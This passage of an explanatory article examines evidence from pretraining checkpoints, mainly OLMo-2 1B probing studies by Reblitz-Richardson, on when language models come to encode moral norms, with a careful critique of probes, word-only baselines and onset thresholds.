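# When moral norm knowledge appears in language models: evidence from pretraining checkpoints and model sizes

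## What is measured, and on which models

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. In pretraining, developers start with random numerical weights, feed the network an enormous amount of writing, and adjust the weights a little after each batch to make the words that actually came next more probable. Nobody labels the sentences as kind or cruel, but the writing is full of praise, blame, apology and punishment, and a network predicts it better if its internal state encodes which acts draw which reactions. Moral norm knowledge is information of this kind about what people, or at least those who wrote the text and labelled the tests, count as right and wrong.

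A base model is a language model that has only gone through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. The chatbots most people have used were trained further, with developers rewarding helpful answers and refusals of harmful requests. That later training teaches norms directly, so researchers need to test base models to find out what a model learns about norms from text prediction alone. To find out when it learns this, they need to test checkpoints saved partway through pretraining.

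A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.90 trillion tokens and 3.48 trillion words in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), so a token averages slightly less than 0.9 words. A training step is one update of the weights on one batch of tokens. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developers save at some step, and it runs as the language model did at that step. Size means the number of weights, or parameters, in millions (M) or billions (B).

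### Suites with saved checkpoints

Most developers publish only the finished weights, or nothing. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers must then either use a final model, which reveals little about how it developed, or pay to train another from scratch. Only a few model families therefore allow researchers to study when moral norm knowledge appears during training, and all of them are small compared with current commercial models.

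The research group EleutherAI built one of these, Pythia, for this sort of work. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight model sizes from 70M to 12B parameters. Each size was trained twice, once on the Pile (a public collection of English text) and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each set, all sizes trained on the same text in the same order, for 143,000 steps or about 300 billion tokens. The developers saved the initial random weights, ten copies at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one copy every 1,000 steps, which makes 154 checkpoints per model. The shared order controls for training data. If the 1B model shows some ability at step 3,000 and the 70M model does not, the difference must come from size or from settings that vary with it, such as the learning rate.

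The control is not quite perfect. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) omits the 2.8B model from its results because that model's checkpoints may not match the published data order. Later work, such as *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024), also uses two smaller Pythia models, with 14M and 31M parameters.

Pythia's 300 billion training tokens are few by later standards. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, the model card for the smallest OLMo 2 model, lists 4 trillion tokens for the 1B and 7B models, 5 trillion for the 13B and 6 trillion for the 32B. Larger OLMo 2 models were therefore often trained on more tokens, so a comparison across them can mix the effects of model size and amount of training data, which Pythia separates.

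For the start of pretraining, the useful release is Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a set of 1B checkpoints at every 1,000 steps from step 0. Ai2 produced them after the official run, from the same initial weights, and warns that the two runs are not identical, since large training jobs never repeat exactly. This release and the official one both include checkpoints at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so the runs can be compared at those steps. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), the main study of moral content in this model family, uses 37 of the early checkpoints, from step 0 to step 36,000, and 20 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, a newer and larger model.

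Amber, the first model of the LLM360 project, is a 6.7B English model with the same architecture as Meta's LLaMA 7B. Liu and colleagues shuffled 1.26 trillion tokens, split them into 360 equal chunks and released 360 checkpoints. Source code makes up 292 billion of those tokens (about 23%), compared with about 2% of the OLMo 2 mixture, so a billion tokens of Amber's data presumably contain less writing about people and how they treat each other than a billion tokens of OLMo 2's.

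| Series | Size | Tokens covered | Checkpoints | Tokens between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 300 billion | 154 per model | 2.1 billion (much less before step 512) |
| OLMo-2 1B early training | 1B | 76 billion | 37 | 2.1 billion |
| Olmo 3 7B, main pretraining stage | 7B | 5.9 trillion | 20 in the moral probing study | about 310 billion on average |
| Amber | 6.7B | 1.26 trillion | 360 | 3.5 billion |

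### How far into training the early checkpoints reach

Studies usually report steps, and a step is a different amount of text in different models. For OLMo-2 1B, Walsh and colleagues give a batch of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. That is 2,097,152 tokens a step, which happens to be Pythia's figure too. Step 1,000 of OLMo-2 1B therefore comes after about 2.1 billion tokens, or roughly 1.9 billion words, and step 36,000 after 75.5 billion tokens, which Reblitz-Richardson rounds to 76 billion. Ai2's own checkpoint labels agree: 21 billion tokens at step 10,000 and 63 billion at step 30,000. The 7B model of the same family uses batches twice as large, so its step 1,000 comes after 4.2 billion tokens. (Even the token is not a fixed unit, because Pythia and OLMo 2 split text with different vocabularies.)

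Sources differ on the length of the full OLMo-2 1B training run. Reblitz-Richardson puts it at about 2.2 trillion tokens. Ai2's technical report and model card both give 4 trillion, followed by 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. Ai2's figure is the one to use because Ai2 trained the model. The 36,000 steps cover about 1.9% of the run on that figure, or 3.4% on the lower one, so the dense checkpoints show only the opening of pretraining either way. Reblitz-Richardson describes probe accuracy as flat for the remaining 90% of training, but "training" there means these 36,000 steps, not the roughly 1.9 million that Ai2 ran.

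The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, rises from zero to its peak over the first 2,000 steps. Step 1,000 is halfway through this warm-up, so any ability present by then developed before the model trained at its peak learning rate.

Olmo 3 7B has a similar discrepancy. Reblitz-Richardson gives about 10 trillion tokens for the last checkpoint of its main pretraining stage, at step 1,413,814, while FriendliAI's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B*, a hosted copy of Ai2's card, gives 5.93 trillion. Dividing the smaller total by the number of steps gives 4.19 million tokens a step, almost exactly 2 to the power 22, which is consistent with OLMo 2, whose batch sizes are all powers of two. The larger total gives 7.07 million, which is not close to a power of two. If the smaller total is right, the 20 checkpoints in the moral study are about 310 billion tokens apart on average,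 four times the length of the entire dense 1B series. They can show what happens late in pretraining, but they are too far apart to date when moral norm knowledge first appears.

### Reading, answering and acting

When a model processes a sentence about a nurse who reads a patient's diary, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher may find that these differ consistently from the activations for a sentence about a nurse who reads a patient's chart, so that a simple classifier can tell the two apart. The researcher may instead ask the model whether the nurse did wrong, and the model's answer is called a prompted judgment. A third test would be to give the model access to the diary and observe what it does.

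A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Its activations can carry information that never affects its output, and a base model can fail a question because of how the question is posed. Walsh and colleagues found that OLMo-2 1B, after the main pretraining stage alone, has difficulty scoring above chance on multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. For small base models, they recommend scoring each answer separately by the probability the model assigns to it as a continuation of the question. A chance-level score from a small model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

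People break norms they know well, and a model could do the same. A deployed system's behavior depends heavily on its instructions and on training after pretraining. The question of when moral knowledge appears concerns a model's activations and its prompted judgments, and finding that knowledge in both would not show whether the model follows the norms.

### How a linear probe works

The classifier that reads activations is usually a linear probe. Reblitz-Richardson's recipe is a typical one. The researcher feeds a sentence to a checkpoint whose weights stay fixed. OLMo-2 1B has 16 layers, successive stages of processing, and at each layer it holds a list of 2,048 numbers for every token. Averaging over the tokens gives one list, h, for the whole sentence. The probe then computes

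p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w is a list of 2,048 weights, w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight, and b is a single offset. If p exceeds one half, the probe puts the sentence in the "moral" class. During training, an optimiser adjusts w and b over 50 passes through the labelled sentences so that p comes closer to the labels. Then the researcher scores the probe on sentences it has not seen. On a balanced test, 0.5 is guessing. The procedure starts afresh at each layer of each checkpoint, which for 16 layers and 37 checkpoints means 592 probes per dataset, and the accuracies in order of training make up the curve.

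The classifier is a simple weighted sum because a more powerful one might work out the moral label by itself from raw information about the words. Its success would then be evidence about the classifier rather than the language model. A weighted sum can do very little of this work. But with 2,049 adjustable numbers and 480 training sentences, it can in general fit any labelling of those sentences, including a random one. Accuracy on the training sentences is therefore not evidence about the language model, and the inference depends entirely on accuracy on unseen sentences.

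Testing a probe on unseen sentences does not remove every shortcut. Different words produce different activations even in an untrained network, so a probe may succeed just by detecting which words occur. Researchers therefore compare the probe with a word-only baseline, a second classifier trained only on the words, without the model. If the baseline scores nearly as high as the probe, the probe's score is little evidence of what the model adds. Averaging the activations discards token order, so any effect of how the words combine must already be in the activations as a result of the model's processing.

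### Minimal pairs and moral foundations

Test sentences can reveal their labels in other ways. If the sentences about wrongful acts are longer or mention police more often, a probe can learn to detect length or mentions of police instead of wrongness. The standard defence is to use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in one or two words that change the label. Reblitz-Richardson's basic set pairs "She betrayed the woman" with "She greeted the woman", which have the same subject, object and grammar.

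The label in this basic set separates morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, not right from wrong. A perfect score would show that the model's activations mark betrayal as morally charged, but not whether they mark it as bad. The pair also puts all the moral weight on one strong word. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built a second set of 200 pairs in which the action stays constant and the changing words are mild by themselves. In one pair, someone gives the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger or to a wealthy one; in another, someone lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him. Here the label separates the better act from the worse, and it depends on how the mild word combines with the rest of the sentence. A single changing word is still a clue, because a word-only classifier that has met "humiliate" in training will recognise it in another sentence. The stricter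 check is to train the probe on some sentence types and test it on another type with almost none of the same contrasting words.

Somebody also has to decide which moral subjects the pairs should cover. Several test sets take their list from moral foundations theory, the work of the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others. It sorts moral concern into six categories, each with its violation:

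- care and harm
- fairness and cheating
- loyalty and betrayal
- authority and subversion
- sanctity and degradation
- liberty and oppression

Reblitz-Richardson's basic set has 40 pairs for each of the six foundations, 240 in all, drawn from a pool of 1,200 that a language model helped to filter for natural wording. Reblitz-Richardson uses the foundations as a checklist for balanced coverage and does not claim that models or people organise morality this way, so a psychologist who rejects the theory can still accept the test set. Claims about a single foundation are less reliable, because its 40 pairs have to supply both the training and test sentences.

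### The ETHICS benchmark

Minimal pairs are short and artificial. Larger collections of everyday situations exist, and the one that matters most for comparing models is ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced with over 130,000 examples. It has five parts:

- Justice: is this a reasonable ground for treating someone differently, or a reasonable claim about what someone deserves?
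- Virtue: does this character trait fit the person in the scenario?
- Deontology (duties and rules): is this a reasonable excuse for refusing a request, or a reasonable duty of a given role?
- Utilitarianism: which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it?
- Commonsense morality: did the narrator do something clearly wrong?

One deontology item pairs the role "I am a teacher at a high school" with possible duties. Giving the students feedback is reasonable, while cooking them dinner or letting them cheat is not.

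ETHICS scores its five parts in two ways. In utilitarianism and commonsense morality, each answer is scored separately, and guessing earns 50%. In justice, deontology and virtue, items come in groups, and a model gets credit only if it classifies every item in a group correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues put the guessing rate at 6.3% for justice and deontology, which is the chance of guessing four items correctly in a row (1/2 to the fourth power). For virtue, where each scenario has five traits and only one fits, they put it at 8.2%, which matches guessing yes one time in five (0.2 × 0.8⁴). Pure guessing therefore averages 24.2% across the five parts.

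The answers counted as correct are majority opinions. Crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the material, other workers relabelled it, and the researchers removed scenarios with low agreement. The longer commonsense stories come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. Annotators in India scored 93.9% on the commonsense test, so they mostly shared the consensus. The main test deliberately excludes dilemmas. A high score means that a model can predict English speakers' verdicts on uncontroversial cases.

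In the original experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned most models on the benchmark's training examples, nearly 14,000 or more per part, before testing them. Only GPT-3 answered from a few examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned models' scores reflect both what they learned in pretraining and what they learned from the benchmark, so they are not interchangeable with prompted judgments from a base model.

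### Three hypotheses and their curves

If moral knowledge grows smoothly, scores should rise by small amounts over many checkpoints and from each model size to the next, with no short stretch accounting for most of the gain. An apparent jump between widely spaced checkpoints should look gradual when measured at more closely spaced ones.

Moral norm knowledge might instead arrive in stages. Accuracy on each kind of moral content would then stay near chance, rise steeply over a short stretch of training, and level off. Different kinds of content, such as loaded words and acts that are wrong only in context, would rise at different points, in the same order each time the model is trained. Other abrupt changes do occur during pretraining. Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, in Pythia models of 2.8B parameters or more, accuracy on factual and arithmetic tasks began to track how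 often the relevant terms occur in the training text. Earlier checkpoints showed no such link, and smaller models largely lacked it even at the end of training.

A third hypothesis is that moral knowledge simply grows with general ability. Write M for a model's moral score and G for its general ability, both of which depend on training time t and size n. The hypothesis is that M(t, n) = f(G(t, n)) for some fixed function f. If so, plotting M against G should place all checkpoints on one curve, regardless of training time or model size. This hypothesis is compatible with either of the other two, since a jump in G would produce a jump in M, but it rules out moral knowledge developing on its own schedule. Testing it requires non-moral controls on the same checkpoints, such as probes for sentiment or grammar.

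Benchmarks of general competence do not all follow the same curve during training. Liu and colleagues ran four standard benchmarks on all 360 Amber checkpoints. Scores on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and ARC (school science) rose throughout. MMLU scores fell at first and then rose. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, seemed to drift downward. A moral curve could closely match one of these and differ greatly from another, so a finding that moral knowledge tracks general ability depends a good deal on which abilities G includes.

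The method of measurement can also change the apparent shape of a learning curve. A rise that takes 800 steps looks like a jump when checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. A score near its maximum flattens even if the model keeps learning, and all-or-nothing group scoring can make steady improvement look like a late, steep rise. The spacing of the horizontal axis matters too. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) measures Pythia at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, roughly doubling up to step 143,000, which spreads out early changes that an evenly spaced axis compresses. The OLMo-2 1B series has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, and Amber's are 3.5 billion tokens apart. Of these suites, only Pythia, with its ten extra checkpoints up to step 512, can show changes within the first two billion tokens.

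## Probing moral sentences across OLMo checkpoints

In the June 2026 paper, Reblitz-Richardson argues that probe accuracy is a poor way to follow a model through pretraining because it reaches a ceiling early. As a complement, Reblitz-Richardson proposes critical noise, the amount of random noise it takes to break a probe. To show how accuracy rises, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes at every layer of all 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, using four sets of minimal pairs. Two sets concern morality, and the other two, on sentiment and grammar, serve as controls. The probe type and training method are the same for all four sets, so differences between their accuracy curves should come from the sentences.

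### The four sets of sentences

The moral-word set is the basic set of 240 pairs, with contrasts such as "betrayed" and "greeted". The probe is trained on 192 pairs and tested on the other 48. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) explains in the August follow-up, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, that the pairs come from a pool that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, generated from hand-written examples.

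The sentiment set has 210 pairs across ten domains. Each pair replaces a positive adjective with a negative one, such as "excellent food" with "terrible food". The syntax set also has 210 pairs, each with a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. In one pair, "She handed the finished report" becomes "She handed finished the report". Other pairs contain agreement errors or misplaced auxiliary verbs.

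The fourth set, the 200 pairs with mild changing words, matters most here because it puts the moral difference in the context. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 50 pairs for each of four constructions:

- Motive: someone lies to protect her brother, or to humiliate him.
- Target: someone offers her warm coat to a shivering child, or to a bored heir.
- Consequence: someone holds on to savings to provide for her children's education, or to deprive them of it.
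- Role: a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner, or a guilty one.

Every pair had to pass automatic checks. Neither sentence could contain any of 47 strong words such as "murder" or "torture", the two had to share at least 60% of their content words, and their lengths could differ by at most two words. A moral contrast that depends on context tends to need several changed words, but the overlap rule allows only one or two, so it took about five rounds of rewriting to produce pairs that met the rule and still depended on context.

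Some of the labels are debatable. A judge who takes a gift and then frees a prisoner looks corrupt even if the prisoner is innocent, and giving bread to a wealthy stranger is more odd than wrong. Each pair's labels mark the better and worse versions of one act, but the probe classifies each sentence separately, using a single boundary for all of them. Pairs like these probably lower its accuracy somewhat.

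### When each curve crosses 0.70

Reblitz-Richardson defines the onset step as the first checkpoint at which probe accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 0.70.

| Test set | Onset step | Tokens by then | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral word | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.760 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 0.790 | 0.976 |
| Moral meaning from context | 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 0.709 | 0.769 |
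| Syntax | 6,000 | 12.6 billion | 0.717 | 0.774 |

Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a gradient in which a model first separates morally loaded words from neutral ones, then learns moral meaning that depends on how words combine, and masters syntax last. That would be a form of the stages hypothesis. Reblitz-Richardson explicitly avoids claiming that moral reasoning appears at step 1,000.

The order of the last two, contextual moral meaning and syntax, is uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the contextual measurement with four random seeds, each of which split the pairs differently into training and test sets. The onsets were 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000, and the table's 5,000 is where the average of the four curves crosses the threshold. The syntax curve comes from one seed and crosses at 6,000, so contextual moral meaning came before syntax in two runs and after it in the other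 two. The final accuracies, 0.769 and 0.774, are also too close to distinguish, given a standard deviation of 0.030 between seeds on the contextual set.

The late syntax onset also doesn't show that the model learned grammar late, because averaging the activations discards word order. Word order is the only difference between "the finished report" and "finished the report", so the probe has to rely on indirect traces of the error. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences would be a more natural test of grammar.

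The fixed threshold also exaggerates the delay. An accuracy of 0.70 is 43% of the way from guessing to final accuracy for the moral-word probe, but 74% of the way for the contextual probe. If both curves started at 0.5 and closed the same fraction of the remaining gap to their final accuracy at each step, the contextual probe would still cross 0.70 about 2.4 times as late. The reported onsets differ by a factor of five, so the threshold can explain some of the delay but probably not all of it.

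### What a classifier can do with the words alone

A bigger problem is that the four sets differ in how well the words alone predict the label. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with a word-only baseline that gives common words less weight. Both halves of a pair are in the training set or both are in the test set, so the classifier is never tested on one half after training on the other. Scores below 0.5 are subtracted from 1 (0.40 becomes 0.60), because a classifier that is consistently wrong has still found a difference.

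The baselines are 0.86 for moral words, 0.80 for sentiment, 0.63 for contextual moral meaning and 0.59 for syntax. The onsets follow the same order. With four sets, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24, so the match alone is not overwhelming evidence, but it has an obvious explanation. The more a probe can learn from the words alone, the less the language model has to contribute before the probe reaches 0.70. Reblitz-Richardson accepts this point and concludes that onset timing cannot separate contextual moral encoding from differences in how hard the words make each task.

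Subtracting the baselines changes the picture:

| Test set | Word-only baseline | Onset accuracy minus baseline | Final accuracy minus baseline | Share of the baseline's errors removed by step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral word | 0.86 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 71% |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | −0.01 | +0.18 | 88% |
| Moral meaning from context | 0.63 | +0.08 | +0.14 | 38% |
| Syntax | 0.59 | +0.13 | +0.18 | 45% |

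At its onset, step 1,000, the moral-word probe scores ten points lower than a classifier that uses a plain list of words and no language model. The result is therefore weak evidence that OLMo-2 1B had learned anything about morality by then. The words are easier to separate at step 1,000 than at step 0, but even at step 0, with random weights, the average accuracy in one of the paper's runs is 0.59.

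The moral-word probe passes its baseline of 0.86 soon afterwards. In a second run in the same paper, it scored 0.728 at step 1,000 and 0.941 at step 4,000, so it crossed the baseline between those steps. In the August follow-up, Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each moral foundation. The probes' average accuracy was 0.73 at step 1,000, 0.87 at step 2,000 and 0.97 at step 5,000. These probes had less training data and would have their own baselines, but their results suggest a crossing near step 2,000.

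By step 36,000, the moral-word probe, which had the earliest onset, has the smallest margin over its baseline, and the syntax probe has the largest. This comparison is a little unfair to the moral-word probe, because its baseline of 0.86 leaves only 0.14 to gain. The final column adjusts for that by showing the share of the baseline's errors that each probe eliminates, and on this measure the single-word sets lead again. But on both measures, moral words rank below sentiment, and contextual moral meaning ranks below syntax. These results give no sign that moral content is especially easy for a language model to learn.

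The subtraction is only approximate because the two scores are calculated differently. For the contextual set, the baseline comes from five rounds of testing that together cover all 200 pairs, while the probe's score is an average over 16 layers, including weak ones, on 40 test pairs per seed. Reblitz-Richardson set a standard for the contextual probe of ten points above the baseline. The probe's margin was eight points at its onset step and had reached at least ten by step 36,000.

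### Training on three constructions and testing on the fourth

The held-out construction test is stricter because nearly all the contrasting words in it are new to the probe. The probe trains on the 150 pairs from three of the four constructions, say motive, target and consequence, and then classifies the 50 pairs from the fourth. If the probe has only memorised that "humiliate" goes with the worse version, that won't help it classify a pair that contrasts an innocent prisoner with a guilty one.

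On the fully trained OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the probe averaged 0.848 accuracy on the held-out construction, ranging from 0.80 to 0.91 across the four. The word-only classifier reached 0.598 under the same procedure. When trained and tested on the same construction, the probe was 0.20 to 0.28 more accurate than the word-only classifier. These gaps are much larger than the 0.14 in the table above, and here the probe and the classifier were tested in the same way.

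The same test on the early checkpoints shows when this ability develops:

| Step | Tokens | Accuracy on the held-out construction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 0.667 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | above 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 0.78 |
| 9,000 | 18.9 billion | about 0.82 |
| 36,000 | 75.5 billion | 0.83 |
| End of training | trillions | 0.848 |

Most of the rise occurs between steps 2,000 and 9,000. By step 9,000 the model has processed less than half a percent of the 4 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage, and later training adds about three points. This is the best evidence in the study that a language model encodes some moral distinctions very early, and that doing so involves more than recognizing bad words.

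The contextual probe levels off at 0.769 in one analysis and above 0.82 in another, even though the second, which tests on held-out constructions, looks harder. The 0.769 is an average over all 16 layers, including early ones where the contextual signal is weak. The comparison figure for the held-out result comes from a single, much stronger layer. It is 0.858, at layer 7 of the fully trained model, with training and test pairs from the same constructions. In the early checkpoints, the best layers settle at 8 to 10. The splits also differ, since the first analysis uses a fixed 160 training and 40 test pairs per seed and the second holds out whole constructions. Extra training explains little of the difference, because the held-out score had already reached 0.83 at step 36,000.

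This bears on a question Reblitz-Richardson leaves open, which is why contextual moral meaning and syntax both level off near 0.77. The paper proposes that either a 1B model cannot encode them any better or a linear probe on averaged activations cannot extract them any better. A single layer reaches 0.858, which suggests that, at least for the moral set, averaging over layers lowers the score and 0.77 is not the limit of either the model or the probe.

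It is harder to tell how much of the held-out result is about morality. "Protect", "welcome", "safe" and "innocent" are pleasant words, and "humiliate", "unwelcome", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant ones. The sentiment curve shows that a language model learns early that unpleasant words resemble each other, and a probe could use that resemblance to generalize from one construction to the next without combining the words with the rest of the sentence. The word-only classifier treats "guilty" and "hurt" as unrelated words, so its failure at 0.598 does not rule out this shortcut. A fairer baseline would average the vectors that represent each word in isolation, which capture similarity between words but not context.

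The target construction gives some evidence that the probe learned more than whether words are pleasant. In the pair "the hungry stranger" and "the wealthy stranger", the unpleasant word belongs to the better act, as it does with the shivering child and the bored heir. A probe that had learned only to separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones would get such pairs backwards, but no held-out construction scored below 0.80. This argument is good if most of the 50 target pairs are built this way and the probe, unlike the word-only classifier, gets no credit for being consistently wrong. Scores for individual target pairs would settle the question.

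Reblitz-Richardson puts more weight on the role construction, where the word-only baseline is lowest (0.57) and the probe still reaches 0.85, or 0.81 when that construction is held out. Both sentences in a role pair are meant to contain the same components in different arrangements. The published examples do not quite fit that description, because here too a single charged word changes: the judge's prisoner is innocent or guilty, and a senator's amendment protects or exposes whistleblowers. "Protect" also appears in the motive pairs, on the same side of the moral contrast.

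The gap between the two moral sets shrinks when each is compared with its own word-only score. The held-out test passes its word-only score by step 2,000 (0.667 against about 0.60), roughly when the moral-word probe seems to pass its own. Moral words may still come first, since the moral-word curve gets close to its ceiling by step 4,000 and the held-out curve only by step 9,000. But the apparent 4,000-step delay in the onset table is perhaps better described as two overlapping rises, one of which takes longer to finish.

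### Whether anything jumps

According to Reblitz-Richardson, the moral-word and sentiment curves go from chance to their plateau within one 1,000-step interval, while the contextual and syntax curves rise over 3,000 to 5,000 steps. The paper compares the sharp curves to grokking, in which a network suddenly switches from memorising examples to handling new ones. Power and colleagues documented grokking in small networks in 2022. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that a model acquires a feature abruptly if local word statistics are enough for it, and gradually if it has to combine several words.

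The moral-word accuracies do not support the first half of this claim. In the run with published values at several steps, accuracy rises from 0.590 at step 0 to 0.728 at step 1,000 and 0.941 at step 4,000, and eventually reaches 0.954. Less than two fifths of the total rise occurs in the first 1,000 steps. The follow-up's averages show the same pattern, with 0.73, 0.87 and 0.97 at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000. Accuracy climbs quickly, then slows as it nears the ceiling, and the held-out curve has a similar shape on a longer scale.

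The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and accuracy climbs over several intervals, so the whole rise did not happen in a single jump. Within the first interval, though, accuracy might have risen evenly, or stayed at 0.59 for 900 steps and then risen sharply. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and claims only that the transitions look step-like at this spacing. The learning-rate warm-up may also explain some of the changes in how fast accuracy rises during the first 2,000 steps.

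### The six moral foundations

The moral-word set is balanced across the six moral foundations, so one might ask which foundation a model picks up first. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each foundation on 32 pairs and tested it on the remaining eight pairs (16 sentences). The table gives the number of sentences classified correctly at the best of the 16 layers.

| Foundation | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 |
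|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 11 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Care | 11 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Fairness | 12 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Sanctity | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Loyalty | 10 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Liberty | 11 | 15 | 14 | 16 |

Authority seems to come first, then care and fairness, then the rest. But authority leads care by only two sentences at step 1,000, and care and liberty each lose a sentence between one checkpoint and a later one, a fluctuation one would expect from so small a test. Reblitz-Richardson notes in the follow-up that even a score of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 0.79. For 14 out of 16, the corresponding 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98.

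Choosing the best layer inflates the scores as well. The step-0 column looks better than chance, at 10 to 12 out of 16, although the network has learned nothing. Someone guessing on 16 sentences gets 8 right on average, but the best of 16 independent guessers gets between 11 and 12. (The layers of a network are not independent, so the real inflation should be somewhat smaller.)

The largest gap at step 1,000 is between authority (16) and loyalty (10). If the two were equally easy, a gap that wide would appear about 2% of the time. That would be suggestive if someone had predicted this gap, but it is the largest of the fifteen possible comparisons among six foundations. There may be a real difference in how soon the vocabulary of command and disobedience becomes separable, but this test cannot establish it. The data do support the finding that the six foundations stabilise by about step 3,000,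 which is all that Reblitz-Richardson treats as reliable.

The choice of neutral sentences can also affect these results. With an earlier version of the dataset, the liberty probe was unstable across training. It became stable after Reblitz-Richardson removed some supposedly neutral sentences that had moral content.

### One model and one training run

All four curves come from one pretraining run of one 1B model. The four seeds on the contextual set change how the sentences are divided and, in the three later repeats, the probe's starting weights. The language model is the same for every seed, so the repeats cannot show whether another training run would produce the same order. Reblitz-Richardson has not yet run the contextual probe on Olmo 3 7B but calls this the obvious next step. Other researchers have used that model's later checkpoints to study harmful content.

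The moral-word, sentiment and syntax curves have one seed each, and Reblitz-Richardson did not fix the random starting weights of their probes. This probably explains why two runs of the moral-word probe give 0.760 and 0.728 at step 1,000. A difference of this size doesn't change the general shape of the curve, but it could shift an onset defined by a threshold of 0.70. An unfixed seed caused a bigger problem in the follow-up. An analysis of the angles between probes seemed to show the model switching between two states, with spikes at every 5,000th step. When Reblitz-Richardson fixed the seed, this pattern vanished, while the accuracy curve stayed the same. Researchers who find stages in data like these should first check that the probes did not produce them.

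The moral-word set also lacks three standard checks: holding out every pair with a given word such as "betray", rephrasing the test sentences, and building pairs in which surface features point to the wrong label. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the held-out construction test makes the first and last of these unnecessary, and leaves rephrasing for later. That argument holds for the claim about context but is weaker for the moral-word curve, which uses different sentences and a different label, moral against neutral. Moral sentences are also usually emotional, and the follow-up acknowledges that no control yet separates the two.

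All the test sentences are in English, and the study has one author, who used Claude for code and drafting. But Reblitz-Richardson has released the code, the sentences and the results for each checkpoint, and the experiments took about six hours on a laptop, so the findings are easier to check than most results about pretraining.

### A proposal for successive stages

An essay on an online forum extends the idea of stages into a training plan. Its premise is that developers should consider the order in which a model sees moral material as well as its content. A model would first learn to recognise simple categories such as harm, care, trust and deception. It would then see the same patterns in many settings until it could recognise, for example, a betrayal in an unfamiliar form. Third, it would see conflicts between norms, such as honesty that hurts someone. Finally, stories about capable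 agents who act with restraint would give the model a stable moral character from which to answer.

The evidence for this is indirect. The essay cites Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), who kept the content of safety training fixed and varied only when in pretraining it began. Starting 20% to 60% of the way through, after a short opening phase on safe text alone, often gave the models the most robust safety behavior. Earlier starts made safe and harmful examples easier for linear probes to separate. The essay also cites Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2024), who found that some mathematical skills develop in a regular order even when the training text is shuffled, and older experiments in which early training limited what a network could learn later.

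These findings make it plausible that timing matters, but none of them tests the four stages. The safety experiments measure the effect of material that developers added on purpose, rather than what a model picks up from ordinary text. Reblitz-Richardson's curves are relevant at most to the step from the first stage to the second, from recognising moral words to recognising moral differences in context. In OLMo-2 1B, the two curves rise over overlapping periods and both rises are nearly complete within the first 19 billion tokens, even though no one arranged the text by moral difficulty.

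## Measures that keep moving after probe accuracy levels off

The moral-word probe has an average accuracy of 0.941 at step 4,000 and 0.954 at step 36,000. OLMo-2 1B processed another 67 billion tokens between those checkpoints, but the accuracy curve shows almost nothing about how this training affected its moral representations. They may have stopped changing, or they may have kept changing in ways that don't affect accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which side of the probe's boundary each sentence falls on, so it stays the same when a sentence moves from just inside the correct side to deep inside it.

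Reblitz-Richardson therefore applied two other measures to the same 37 checkpoints. The June paper measures how much random noise a probe can withstand, and the August follow-up measures the angles between probes for different moral foundations.

### How critical noise works

The researcher trains a probe on clean activations and then keeps it fixed. For each test sentence, the researcher adds a random number to each of the 2,048 activations at that layer and scores the probe again. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so a larger σ means more noise. The critical noise of a layer is the smallest σ that brings the probe's accuracy below 0.6:

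σ* = min { σ in S : A(f, h + ε) < 0.6 }, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

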